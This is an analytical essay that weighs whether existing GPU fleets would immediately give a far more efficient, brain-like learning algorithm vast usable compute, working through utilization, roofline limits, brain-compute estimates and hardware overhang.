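# Whether installed GPU fleets would give an efficient new algorithm instant enormous compute

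## The question and the terms it needs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia and its competitors developed GPUs for video games. Researchers later found that they could also train neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights. Companies have since installed millions of GPUs and similar AI chips, mainly to train and run large language models, which learn from text by predicting what comes next. Nearly all of these models use the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. The installed fleet is the AI chips already running in data centers, along with their memory, network and power. The transformer is the incumbent, the method companies bought the fleet for.

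Suppose a research group now discovers a learning algorithm that matches the transformer's results with a thousandth of the operations. The algorithm is very different from a transformer, and its first version wastes most of each GPU's capacity. On one view, the waste hardly matters. Even if the chips do only a tenth as much useful work per second as they do with transformers, the group still gets a hundred times more from each chip, and the chips are already installed. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) gives a recent version of this view. Alexander attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, and writes that "we've already scaled up". He argues that any leading laboratory that found a new method in 2030 and was willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

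The rival view is that a method poorly suited to GPUs would need new chips first. In a forum thread titled *David Eagleman Podcast with Jeff Hawkins*, a member of the Thousand Brains Project, which bases its AI on Hawkins's theory of the cortex, wrote that GPUs suit ordinary neural networks but not architectures that need only a tiny subset of their weights for each input. The project runs its software on ordinary processors (CPUs) and hopes to work with groups that design special hardware.

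That choice shows a bad match between one architecture and one kind of chip, but not whether millions of badly matched GPUs would still be worth having. A purpose-built chip might run the new method a hundred times faster than a GPU, which would be a good reason to build one. But if a GPU running the new method already outperforms a GPU running a transformer, there would be no need to wait for that chip before using the method.

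### What the installed chips do well

GPUs work best when multiplying large dense matrices, which are big grids of numbers with few zeros, because the chip can reuse each number it fetches many times. Multiplying two n by n matrices the ordinary way takes about 2n³ multiplications and additions on 2n² numbers, so the chip does about n operations for every number it brings in from memory. A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does per byte fetched. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, and a GPU can do far more operations per second than it can move bytes. A reader's comment under Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* (2023) puts Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion operations per second on dense matrices and about one trillion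 bytes per second from memory. At those rates, the chip has to do roughly 100 to 1,000 operations on each byte it fetches to stay fully occupied.

Even today's language models need help to use GPUs efficiently. A model writing for a single user does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches. Operators therefore use batching, processing many inputs together so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* reports the highest output per GPU when a machine serves many clients at once. Programmers have also spent years working on kernels, the low-level programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU. A new algorithm could use the existing kernels for matrix multiplication, but it might need new ones for other operations.

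Training a large model requires a cluster, which combines many chips with a fast network between them, power, cooling, and software that decides which job runs where. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) argues for optimizing all of these across a whole gigawatt-scale fleet instead of machine by machine. The arrangement can matter as much as the chips. According to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, the same accelerators in two different configurations can yield entirely different capabilities. In its example, an Nvidia platform uses one set of GPUs for the memory-heavy phase of running a model and another for the arithmetic-heavy phase. Operators get more work from the same hardware, even though the chips' listed specifications stay the same.

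This matters when reading counts of the fleet, which are usually given in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data center GPU introduced in 2022, and analysts calculate it from peak specifications. The *Publications* page of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs (Google's AI chips) at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or 2 million H100e. The same page reports an index that also rates chips by their memory and the links between them. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A count by peak arithmetic therefore missed more than half of the year's growth in capacity for the workload that companies buy chips to run. For an unfamiliar algorithm, the count could overstate or understate capacity by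 even more.

### Three fractions with one name

Peak throughput is the most operations per second a chip can do under ideal conditions. Manufacturers print this figure on datasheets, but real programs don't meet those conditions. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists this problem first among those affecting measures of computing power. Utilization here means the useful operations a chip does per second divided by its peak throughput. For language models, engineers report it as model FLOP utilization (MFU), where a FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

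People in the industry also use "utilization" for two other fractions. One is the share of time a chip is busy. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool displays this number, and it counts a chip as busy whenever any kernel is running, however slowly. The other is the share of a fleet that has work assigned to it. Suppose a company with 100,000 GPUs assigns jobs to 80,000 of them, those chips are busy 90 percent of the time, and while busy they do useful operations at 35 percent of peak. A report could give 80, 90 or 35 percent as the company's utilization. The product of the three, about 25 percent, is the share of the whole fleet's peak that goes to useful operations.

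Published figures are easy to misread for this reason. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) compares a utilization of 78 percent with an industry baseline of 25–35 percent. The 78 percent comes from a site rated at 59.5 of the paper's standard units, which could supply 42,840 unit-hours in a 720-hour month and delivers 33,437. It measures the share of rated capacity that reaches customers, so it is not comparable to an MFU.

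The claim about new algorithms concerns useful operations as a fraction of peak. An inefficient program can keep every chip in a fleet busy around the clock while doing useful work at 1 percent of peak, and the claim is that even this would be enough. Idle chips and idle hours are covered by a separate term, the obtainable share, which is the fraction of the installed fleet that the holder of a new algorithm could use within a stated time. That fraction would be small for most discoverers. Even the leading AI companies don't use most of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*).

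"Useful" also needs defining, because a GPU can multiply at full speed while most of its work is wasted. The commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that connections in the cortex are sparse, so a GPU imitating them with dense matrices would handle about ten times as many connections as really exist, and about nine-tenths of its multiplications would be by zero. An analyst can count these wasted multiplications as extra operations in the algorithm or as low utilization of the hardware, but doing both would count the same loss twice. It is cleaner to count only the operations that the algorithm's mathematics requires and to treat the rest as low utilization.

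### Algorithmic gain and effective compute

Algorithmic gain is the number of operations the old method needs for a result, divided by the number the new method needs for the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally and calls it compute-equivalent gain. If A is the old training method and A′ the new one, the gain is a function f(C) such that A′ performs as well with C/f(C) operations as A does with C. In the opening example, f(C) is 1,000.

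Effective compute is the number of operations the incumbent algorithm would need to match the new algorithm's performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual formula, which multiplies training compute by the efficiency gain. A run of 10²⁴ operations with a thousandfold gain therefore counts as 10²⁷. The formula counts only operations the chips complete, so the training compute figure already includes any loss from poor utilization.

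Epoch AI calls the picture oversimplified, mainly because it treats the gain as a constant. Gundlach and colleagues wrote f as a function of C for this reason. When they compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers displaced, they found that transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of prediction error and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. A figure such as "a thousandfold gain" is therefore incomplete without the scale at which it applies.

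The definition has a second weakness, which matters more for this question. It assumes that the incumbent could get the same result with enough operations. If no amount of computing would let a transformer match the new method, the gain is infinite and effective compute stops being a useful measure. Some of the people who most expect a new kind of algorithm believe transformers are limited in this way.

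### What a brain-like algorithm would be

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is one of them. Here, a brain-like algorithm means a hypothetical learning algorithm that works on the principles of the human cortex, rather than a transformer trained on text. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents the biological idea that the neocortex handles most complex thought, yet has a relatively simple structure that is consistent across regions. This suggests that the neocortex applies one general learning method to many kinds of input. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes adds that the design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and that this one design was enough for humans to invent farming, science and computers.

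The expectation of efficiency comes partly from how little experience a person needs to become competent, compared with the amount of text used to train a language model. It also rests on a distinction Byrnes drew in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) between simulating neurons and implementing what the neurons compute. Thirty neurons wired in a loop may produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer who understands this can replace them with one line of code for a sine wave. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that human-level AI of this kind would take a thousandth of the computing that went into training language models in 2022. Strictly, this isn't an algorithmic gain, since Byrnes does not think those models could reach the same result however much computing they used.

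No such algorithm exists yet. Byrnes writes of the cortex that "nobody knows how it works." Dozens of theories contradict one another, and the simulations that accompany some of them are toy models. The brain is good evidence that an efficient learner is possible, but much weaker evidence about how the eventual program would behave on a GPU, because nobody can measure the program's memory traffic until it is written.

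### Overhang, and how fast is "instant"

If such a program arrived and ran on the installed fleet, the result would be what forecasters call a hardware overhang. The standard definition comes from *Hardware overhang*, published in 2018 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The term describes a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time someone develops the software. Once one powerful system exists, many probably do. *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with a case in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while.

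This definition covers only running a system. Training one is separate and may take much more compute, though perhaps not for a brain-like algorithm. The definition also requires that owners be able to divert their hardware to the new software, so chips that can't run it at a tolerable speed don't count toward an overhang, however many there are. If the algorithm needed something other than GPUs, even a world with millions of them would fall under the alternative, in which the first systems are expensive and rare.

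AI Impacts leaves open how soon "as soon as" is, and the word "instant" in the claim has at least three readings.

On the strictest reading, "instant" means within days. The discoverer would need to control a large cluster already, have code that runs on existing kernels, and be willing to stop other work. This is plausible for running copies of a finished model, but training one from scratch is harder to do in that time. Byrnes estimated in 2021 that training would take 140 days. He started from the 14-day training run of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, and scaled it up to the amount of computing in thirty years of human learning. Larger clusters would shorten that only to the extent that the algorithm can run in parallel.

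A looser reading allows months, enough time for engineers to write kernels, spread the program over many chips, and rent or reassign machines. Alexander seems to mean something like this when he predicts "a few months of confusion" if transformers stall, while laboratories test proposals they already have.

The loosest reading of "instant" is "before new chips could be made". A new chip typically takes two to three years to design and produce, so preparing an algorithm could take a year or more and still count as instant. This is the reading the rival view directly denies.

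Even the loosest reading could be false while the overhang itself was real. In the same 2021 essay, Byrnes predicted a "massive hardware overhang" but guessed that a brain-like algorithm would take three to six years to become a polished, industrial-scale system. Byrnes reasoned by analogy with the seven years between AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that drew the field to GPUs, and the billion-parameter language model GPT-2. Engineers had to build programming frameworks and specialized chips during those years, and Byrnes shortened the figure because much of that work would carry over. Three to six years is still long enough for a chip company to design something better suited, but the delay would come from software, since plenty of hardware would already be available. The estimate also dates from a time when human engineers wrote nearly all such code.

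By 2025 Byrnes expected a far shorter transition, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence. The earlier estimate starts when researchers understand the principle, while the later one starts when a program built on it does something that looks impressive. A good part of the engineering could happen between those two points.

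## The arithmetic of low utilization and high efficiency

A new algorithm that uses GPUs badly can still beat a transformer on the same GPUs if it needs few enough operations. Let P be a chip's peak throughput. If the incumbent needs N operations for some result and runs at utilization u, the chip produces uP/N results per second. With a newcomer that needs N′ operations and runs at utilization u′, the same chip produces u′P/N′. Dividing the newcomer's rate by the incumbent's cancels P and leaves:

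advantage on the same chips = algorithmic gain × (new utilization ÷ incumbent utilization)

Suppose a new algorithm needs one-thousandth as many operations as a transformer, but runs at 10 percent of peak while the transformer runs at 40 percent. The new algorithm is still 250 times faster (1,000 × 10 ÷ 40), so a job that took 250 days takes one day. The two break even when the new algorithm's utilization equals the transformer's divided by the efficiency gain, which here is 0.04 percent.

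With a smaller gain of 10 and a utilization of 0.1 percent, the advantage falls to 0.025, so the new method is forty times slower than a transformer on the same hardware. The table assumes throughout that the incumbent runs at 40 percent utilization.

| Algorithmic gain | Advantage at 10% utilization | Advantage at 1% | Advantage at 0.1% | Break-even utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 4% |
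| 100 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.04% |

People disagree about the numbers that go into the formula, which is hard to dispute in itself. For a brain-like algorithm, estimates of the gain come mostly from estimates of how much computing a human brain does.

### How many operations a brain needs

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

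The method Carlsmith trusted most starts from the brain's wiring. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each one carries about 0.1 to 1 signals per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith checked this against other methods. Scaling up from image classifiers, which do part of the visual cortex's job, gave about 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gave 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, but he put less weight on those estimates.

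He was looking for an amount that would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to build a new bridge, but a better design might use far fewer.

Steven Byrnes argued for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*. He thought 10¹⁴ synapses was a much better estimate than 10¹⁵, and traced the higher number partly to an unexplained figure in a talk. He also preferred 0.1 signals per second to 1, and one operation per signal to 100. He then divided by perhaps another 100, "without justification" by his own account, because he expected writing the neurons' algorithm directly to take less computation than simulating them. He concluded that 10¹⁴ operations per second was a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090 gaming card does about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations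 per second. Byrnes gave 75 percent odds that one gaming PC with that card could run a human-level AI at human speed, defining "human-level" as being as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann.

The factor of 100 is the least supported step. Byrnes later illustrated it with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful emulator needed a 3-gigahertz PC, but emulators good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, at less than a hundredth of that clock speed.

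However, those programmers could tell which details to leave out because they knew what the console was supposed to do, and nobody knows that about the cortex. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss an important principle of the brain's design and make up for it with brute force, which could leave his estimate too low by a factor of a thousand or more. When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 3,000 times his figure. He thought some of the gap might come from Metaculus's easier definition of human parity, which a very large language model might meet by brute force.

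### From running a brain to training one

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). Epoch AI describes TAI as having an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. One of Cotra's six hypotheses, the "lifetime anchor", is that training takes about as much computing as a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations.

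This much computing cost about $10 million in 2019. On that basis, Byrnes claimed in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that training could plausibly cost less than $10 million. By "plausibly" he meant a probability above about 25 percent, assuming that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm, that it differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, that people can understand it although nobody does yet, and that somebody eventually will.

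Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent. She also raised its median a thousandfold, to 10²⁷ operations, and a further adjustment brought it to about 10²⁸. One reason was that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. Byrnes answered that an algorithm like the brain's should learn from about as little experience as a brain does. That follows from his assumptions, but it doesn't show that Cotra was wrong, because she was estimating what the algorithms of 2020 would need.

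Another reason to discount the lifetime anchor was that no company had built a transformative system. AlphaStar took about 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million to train, so if ten times as much computing were enough to produce such a system, some rich company would probably have built one. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ operations and discounted everything up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability. Byrnes replied that companies can't train a model with an algorithm nobody has discovered. His reply is sound, though it seems to merely restate his premise, because the absence of such a system is evidence about known methods but only weak evidence about unknown ones.

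Cotra also drew on a comparison between human technology and nature. Manufactured things typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. Byrnes objected that using this comparison counts human inefficiency twice. By his estimate, a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a brain uses 20 watts, so the conversion from neurons to chip operations already includes a 10,000-fold loss of energy efficiency. Another factor of 1,000 would raise the computer's power use to 200 megawatts.

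This is his best reply, but it doesn't answer Cotra's point that babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. A program without them would need extra training or a lot of trial and error by its designers. In his 2021 essay, Byrnes set aside the objections that would have required a long discussion of neuroscience.

Cotra's last doubt was that technology rarely jumps so far at once. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he gives a few examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. AI progress since 2020 has not supported his case so far. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report, Scott Alexander finds that AI improved through larger data centers and steady algorithmic progress, with no new paradigm.

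### A thousandth of which model?

By 2025 Byrnes had lowered the training figure again, to a thousandth of the compute used for the language models of 2022. He was referring to GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the new method would need 2 × 10²², a fiftieth of the lifetime anchor. His 2023 figure implies a similar total, since a brain running at 10¹⁴ operations per second does about 6 × 10²² in twenty years. The two estimates aren't independent, because both depend on his opinions about what the brain computes.

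The size of the advantage depends heavily on the choice of GPT-4 as the baseline. Alexander's retrospective cites an estimate that algorithmic progress makes training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after four years a transformer could reach GPT-4's level with about 1/81 of the original operations. A method a thousand times as efficient as GPT-4's would then be only about 12 times as efficient as current transformers, and its advantage at 10 percent utilization would be about 3-fold instead of 250-fold.

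Byrnes would reject this calculation because he doesn't think transformers could match a brain-like system with any amount of compute. In a note added in 2026, he also calls the usual account of their algorithmic progress "somewhat misleading". If he is right about transformers' limits, there is no finite efficiency gain to put in the formula, and it would be more useful to estimate how many brain-like systems the installed chips could run.

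### Counting copies

An H100 has a peak throughput of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A company with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s running at 10 percent utilization therefore gets 3 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. If a brain needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the company can run 300,000 brains at human speed, one per chip. If a brain needs 10¹⁵, the company can run 30,000, at ten chips each. Carlsmith's wider estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ gives a range from 3 million brains down to 300.

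Even 30,000 copies would be a large research staff, and each copy, running continuously, would work as many hours a week as four full-time employees. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. If each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second and the chips ran at 10 percent utilization, that would take hundreds of millions of H100e, though he regards 10¹⁴ as a ceiling and may have better utilization in mind.

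This count doesn't depend on how efficient transformers are, so it doesn't require choosing a baseline. Its weakness is the brain estimate, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, while lowering the assumed utilization from 10 percent to 1 percent would change the count by only a factor of ten.

### Faster training, larger models or more copies

A company could spend its surplus computing on training the same model faster, training a larger one, or running more copies. The advantage formula compares two ways of getting the same result, so it applies most directly to faster training. On 300,000 H100e at 40 percent utilization, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 46 hours. A run that needed a thousandth of the operations would take 11 minutes, even at 10 percent utilization.

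An 11-minute run is unrealistic because learning happens in steps that build on earlier ones, and chips working together have to exchange results. Byrnes considered this in 2021, when a comparison by AI Impacts suggested that the supercomputers of 2015 moved information too slowly to run a brain even in real time, a speed at which training would take decades.

He replied that most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips divided a brain among them, each would handle a cube about 13.5 millimeters across, and most signals would stay on one chip. He estimated that traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of the brain's total, but warned that he was no expert on the subject. Even at a hundred times human speed, thirty years of experience would take almost four months. A company that couldn't speed up a single run could use its remaining chips for experiments. Byrnes expects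 developers to need many small experiments and only one or two full-length runs.

The formula doesn't cover a larger model, because 250 times as much computing doesn't make a system 250 times as capable. The first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, that going from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI in general, the commenter expected each tenfold increase in computing to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability around the level of top experts. At that rate, a 250-fold surplus would add about 2.9 standard deviations, roughly the distance between an average person and the best in 500. That would be a major improvement, but nobody has measured the rate for a brain-like system.

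The formula works for counting copies only if the efficiency gain and the utilization are measured for running the system, because a method that takes little compute to train may still take a lot to run. Byrnes points out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. For language models, he cites an estimate that the same ratio could reach several hundred million. The savings he expects are therefore mostly in training.

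Byrnes's own rough comparison of running costs favors transformers. He estimated that GPT-3 got about ten times as much thinking out of each operation as the language areas of the cortex do, assuming the whole cortex does 10¹⁴ operations per second. A commenter estimated that the two were about equal. On Byrnes's numbers, brain-like systems would be at a tenfold disadvantage, or fortyfold if they ran at 10 percent utilization and transformers at 40 percent. Companies would then run brain-like systems for what transformers couldn't do, and would pay more for each thought.

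### What the figures take for granted

An immediate compute surplus depends on the thousandfold gain being real and arriving early. The first commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects the first versions of a new paradigm to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than a brain and to improve gradually. A system that needed a thousand times the lifetime anchor would take 10²⁷ operations to train, fifty times as many as GPT-4. There would be no surplus at first, and training would be possible only because of the installed fleet.

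Utilization also has to stay near 10 percent. A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay argued that a GPU would need about 10¹⁷ dense operations per second to imitate the brain's 10¹⁴ sparse ones, a utilization of 0.1 percent. The commenter separately estimated, from limits on memory bandwidth, that each brain would require 100 gaming cards. At 0.1 percent utilization, a thousandfold gain yields only a 2.5-fold advantage, and the company with 300,000 H100e could run 3,000 brains at 10¹⁴ operations per second instead of 300,000.

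For the advantage to stay large, the gain also can't shrink much as models grow. If a gain of 1,000 halved with every tenfold increase in training compute, it would be only about 16 for a run a million times larger. At 10 percent utilization, the advantage would be about 4.

The discoverer also needs chips. With an advantage of 250, a group would need 1,200 H100e to match what a company gets from 300,000 with transformers, so a few dozen would not be enough.

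Finally, the claim of instant compute requires engineers to write efficient software quickly, and Byrnes's estimates don't support that well. His 2023 figure describes what a human-level system would need three years after the method became widely known, or sooner if AI helped with the work. In 2021 he also expected the new algorithm to need less computing than a simulated brain only after a few years of work on its efficiency. The low operation counts therefore describe a mature program, but the claim about installed GPUs is about the first version.

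## What limits an unfamiliar algorithm on a GPU

The 10 percent utilization in the examples so far was an assumption. Engineers can check such a guess with the roofline model, which predicts a program's top speed from two figures for the chip and one for the program:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak throughput) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, the two limits look like the outline of a roof. Speed rises in proportion to arithmetic intensity until it reaches peak throughput, then levels off. Extra bandwidth would help only on the slope, and extra arithmetic units only on the flat part.

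Nvidia lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Its peak speed on ordinary dense matrices is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half the listed 1,979 trillion, which applies only to matrices whose zeros follow a regular pattern that the hardware can skip. A program therefore has to do about 295 operations per byte to reach the dense peak. Google's TPU v7, a much newer chip, does 2,300 trillion operations and moves 7.37 trillion bytes per second, so it requires about 312 operations per byte. Speed and bandwidth both more than doubled, but their ratio barely changed, so a program limited by bandwidth gets more done on the newer chip but runs at about the same percentage of peak.

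A program needs about 30 operations per byte to reach 10 percent utilization on an H100, and about 3 to reach 1 percent. A thousandfold algorithmic gain breaks even at 0.04 percent utilization, which requires only one operation for every eight or nine bytes.

*All About Rooflines* (2025), a chapter of the guide *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, calculates the intensity of some common operations. Multiplying two long lists of 16-bit numbers pair by pair and adding the results takes half an operation per byte, which limits an H100 to 0.17 percent of its peak speed. Multiplying a large matrix of weights by a batch of inputs takes about as many operations per byte as there are inputs in the batch, so a GPU needs a batch of about 300 to reach full speed. A language model generating text for one user has a batch of one and runs at about 0.3 percent of peak. Even with ideal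 batches, H100s usually reach only 80–85 percent of their advertised peak.

The H100's peak rate also applies only to matrix multiplication, which the chip does on dedicated circuits called tensor cores. An algorithm that engineers can't express as matrix multiplication has to use the chip's general-purpose units. Nvidia rates those at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, less than 7 percent of the dense peak, and switching to 16-bit numbers would at best double that. Such an algorithm can't get much beyond 10 percent of the peak, even if memory never slows it down.

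### One brain on 955 chips

Suppose a brain-like program tracks individual synapses and handles 10¹⁴ signals per second, the top of the range Byrnes accepts. Each signal requires one operation on one stored connection strength, and the strengths needed at any moment are scattered through memory. An Nvidia GPU fetches memory in blocks of 32 bytes, so reading one byte uses as much memory bandwidth as reading 32.

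The program then has to move 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second. At 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second per chip, that takes 955 H100s for one brain running at human speed. Together those chips could do 9.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, but the program uses only 10¹⁴, or about 0.01 percent. That is below the break-even point, so even with a thousandfold gain, the new method would be about four times slower than a transformer on the same chips. A company with 300,000 H100s could run about 314 brains.

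Utilization depends on the number of operations per byte, so assuming fewer signals doesn't raise it. At 10¹³ signals per second, one brain would need the bandwidth of only 96 chips, but utilization would still be 0.01 percent.

Memory capacity is a separate constraint. At one byte per synapse, a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need 1,250 H100s just to store the synapses.

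The example is pessimistic because it assumes that no two useful bytes share a block. But it covers only reading, and a program that learns also has to write the changed strengths back, which could as much as double the traffic.

### Scattered access

Graph500 is a supercomputer benchmark for this kind of work. The machine searches a huge random network, starting at one point and moving to all its neighbors, then to all of theirs. The score is the number of connections it follows per second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS).

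*Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), counting each signal that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge. With 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses each carrying 0.1 to 2 signals per second, a brain performs 18–640 trillion TEPS. The fastest machine on the 2014 list reached 23 trillion. AI Impacts prefers this measure to counting operations because nobody knows what the brain's operations are, while researchers can count the electrical pulses that carry its long-distance messages. It also suspects that communication limits the brain, which devotes a good deal of its energy and mass to wiring.

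In late 2025 Nvidia reported 410 trillion TEPS on 8,192 H100s in a commercial data center, or 50 billion per chip. At that rate, 10¹⁴ signals per second would take 2,000 H100s, about twice as many as the bandwidth calculation gives, and AI Impacts's full range would take 360 to 12,800. The two estimates agree fairly well, considering that the benchmark also includes traffic between machines.

Nvidia's engineers had to write new software to get this result. It lets GPUs send each other many small messages without involving the CPU. Until recently, the largest jobs of this type ran on CPUs. A comparable entry on the same list used about 9,000 servers, while Nvidia used just over 1,000. The first version of an unfamiliar algorithm would probably not have software this good, although its developers could now borrow Nvidia's approach.

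A brain should be an easier case than Graph500. Nvidia's test network had about 16 connections per point, scattered at random, while a neuron has thousands. A program can store all of a neuron's outgoing connections side by side and read them together whenever the neuron fires. Each entry takes about 4 bytes for the receiving neuron's address and 1 byte for the connection's strength, so a signal requires 5 bytes of traffic instead of 32. One brain then needs the bandwidth of 149 H100s, and utilization rises to 0.07 percent, slightly better than break-even.

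The receiving neurons still get their updates in a scattered order, but there are far fewer neurons than synapses. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives about 20 billion for the neocortex. At 2 bytes each, their running totals take 40 gigabytes, which fits in the chips' fast internal memory if many chips share the job. But the addresses take up storage. At 5 bytes per synapse, the brain needs 500 terabytes, which fills the memory of 6,250 H100s. Those chips have enough bandwidth to run about 42 brains at human speed, so a company could use them well only by running many copies or by running one brain much faster than a person thinks.

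### Steps in sequence

The short time a GPU needs to start each kernel can limit how much faster it runs one brain. According to *Roofline as a Predictive Tool*, a set of course notes, if a kernel finishes in less than about 8 microseconds, the GPU sits idle until the CPU issues the next one.

At human speed, the delay in starting each kernel is harmless. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times per second, so a program can simulate them in steps of one millisecond, which is long enough to start about 125 kernels. At a hundred times human speed, each step is long enough to start only one. Programmers can combine many operations into one kernel, but if a brain were spread over hundreds of chips, the chips would still have to exchange signals after every step.

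Transformers can process all the words of a training text at once because the whole text is available in advance, and this is where their large batches come from. The brain is recurrent: its state at each moment depends on its state just before. A program that copies this recurrence must therefore process its experience in order. A single learner also has a batch of one. Its developers could train many learners in parallel, but they would then need a way to combine what each one learned.

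### Traffic between chips

Links between chips are much slower than a chip's own memory. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink gives each H100 900 gigabytes per second, about a quarter of its memory bandwidth. Between servers, eight GPUs typically share 400 gigabytes per second, or 50 each. *GPUs for LLMs*, a set of notes on the DeepMind guide, notes that Nvidia's later B200 does 2.25 times as many operations as the H100 with the same 400 gigabytes per second between servers. The batch needed to keep the chips busy across servers therefore grows from 2,475 to 5,625. Nvidia addresses this by joining 72 GPUs with fast links in a larger unit.

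If every signal in the brain had to travel from one chip to another, communication between chips would be a worse bottleneck than memory. At 8 bytes per signal, 10¹⁴ signals per second spread over 400 chips would require 2 terabytes per second per chip, forty times what the connection between servers can carry.

Byrnes's estimate in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* is far lower, about a thousandth of the brain's total. He added up two types of signal that would have to leave one of the 400 cubes. The brain has about 160,000 kilometers of insulated long-distance fibers. If a typical fiber is 5 centimeters long and carries 0.1 to 2 signals per second, together they carry 0.3 to 6 billion signals per second. Short fibers that cross a boundary between cubes carry much more, 8 to 160 billion signals per second.

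At 8 bytes per signal, the top of this range is about 3.3 gigabytes per second per chip, well within the 50 available. Byrnes's least reliable estimate is the density of fibers at the boundaries. A second method gave him a density 17 times higher, which raises the traffic to about 53 gigabytes per second, enough to fill the connection. Running a brain at human speed looks feasible either way. Training one at a hundred times human speed would exceed the capacity of the connection between servers even on the lower estimate, so engineers would have to fit most of the brain inside groups of tightly linked chips.

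### Batching across copies

Storing the connections more compactly can't by itself raise utilization to 10 percent. Even if the connections follow such a regular pattern that the program needs no addresses and fetches only one byte per signal, one brain needs the bandwidth of 30 H100s and utilization is only 0.34 percent. To go higher, the program has to use each byte more than once. The table assumes 10¹⁴ signals per second, one operation per signal and a transformer running at 40 percent utilization.

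| How the program reads connections | Bytes fetched per signal | H100s per brain, by bandwidth | Utilization | Advantage with a gain of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, in 32-byte blocks | 32 | 955 | 0.01% | 0.26 |
| Listed by sending neuron, with addresses | 5 | 149 | 0.07% | 1.7 |
| Regular pattern, no addresses | 1 | 30 | 0.34% | 8.5 |
| Regular pattern, each byte serving 30 copies | 0.03 | 1 | 10% | 250 |

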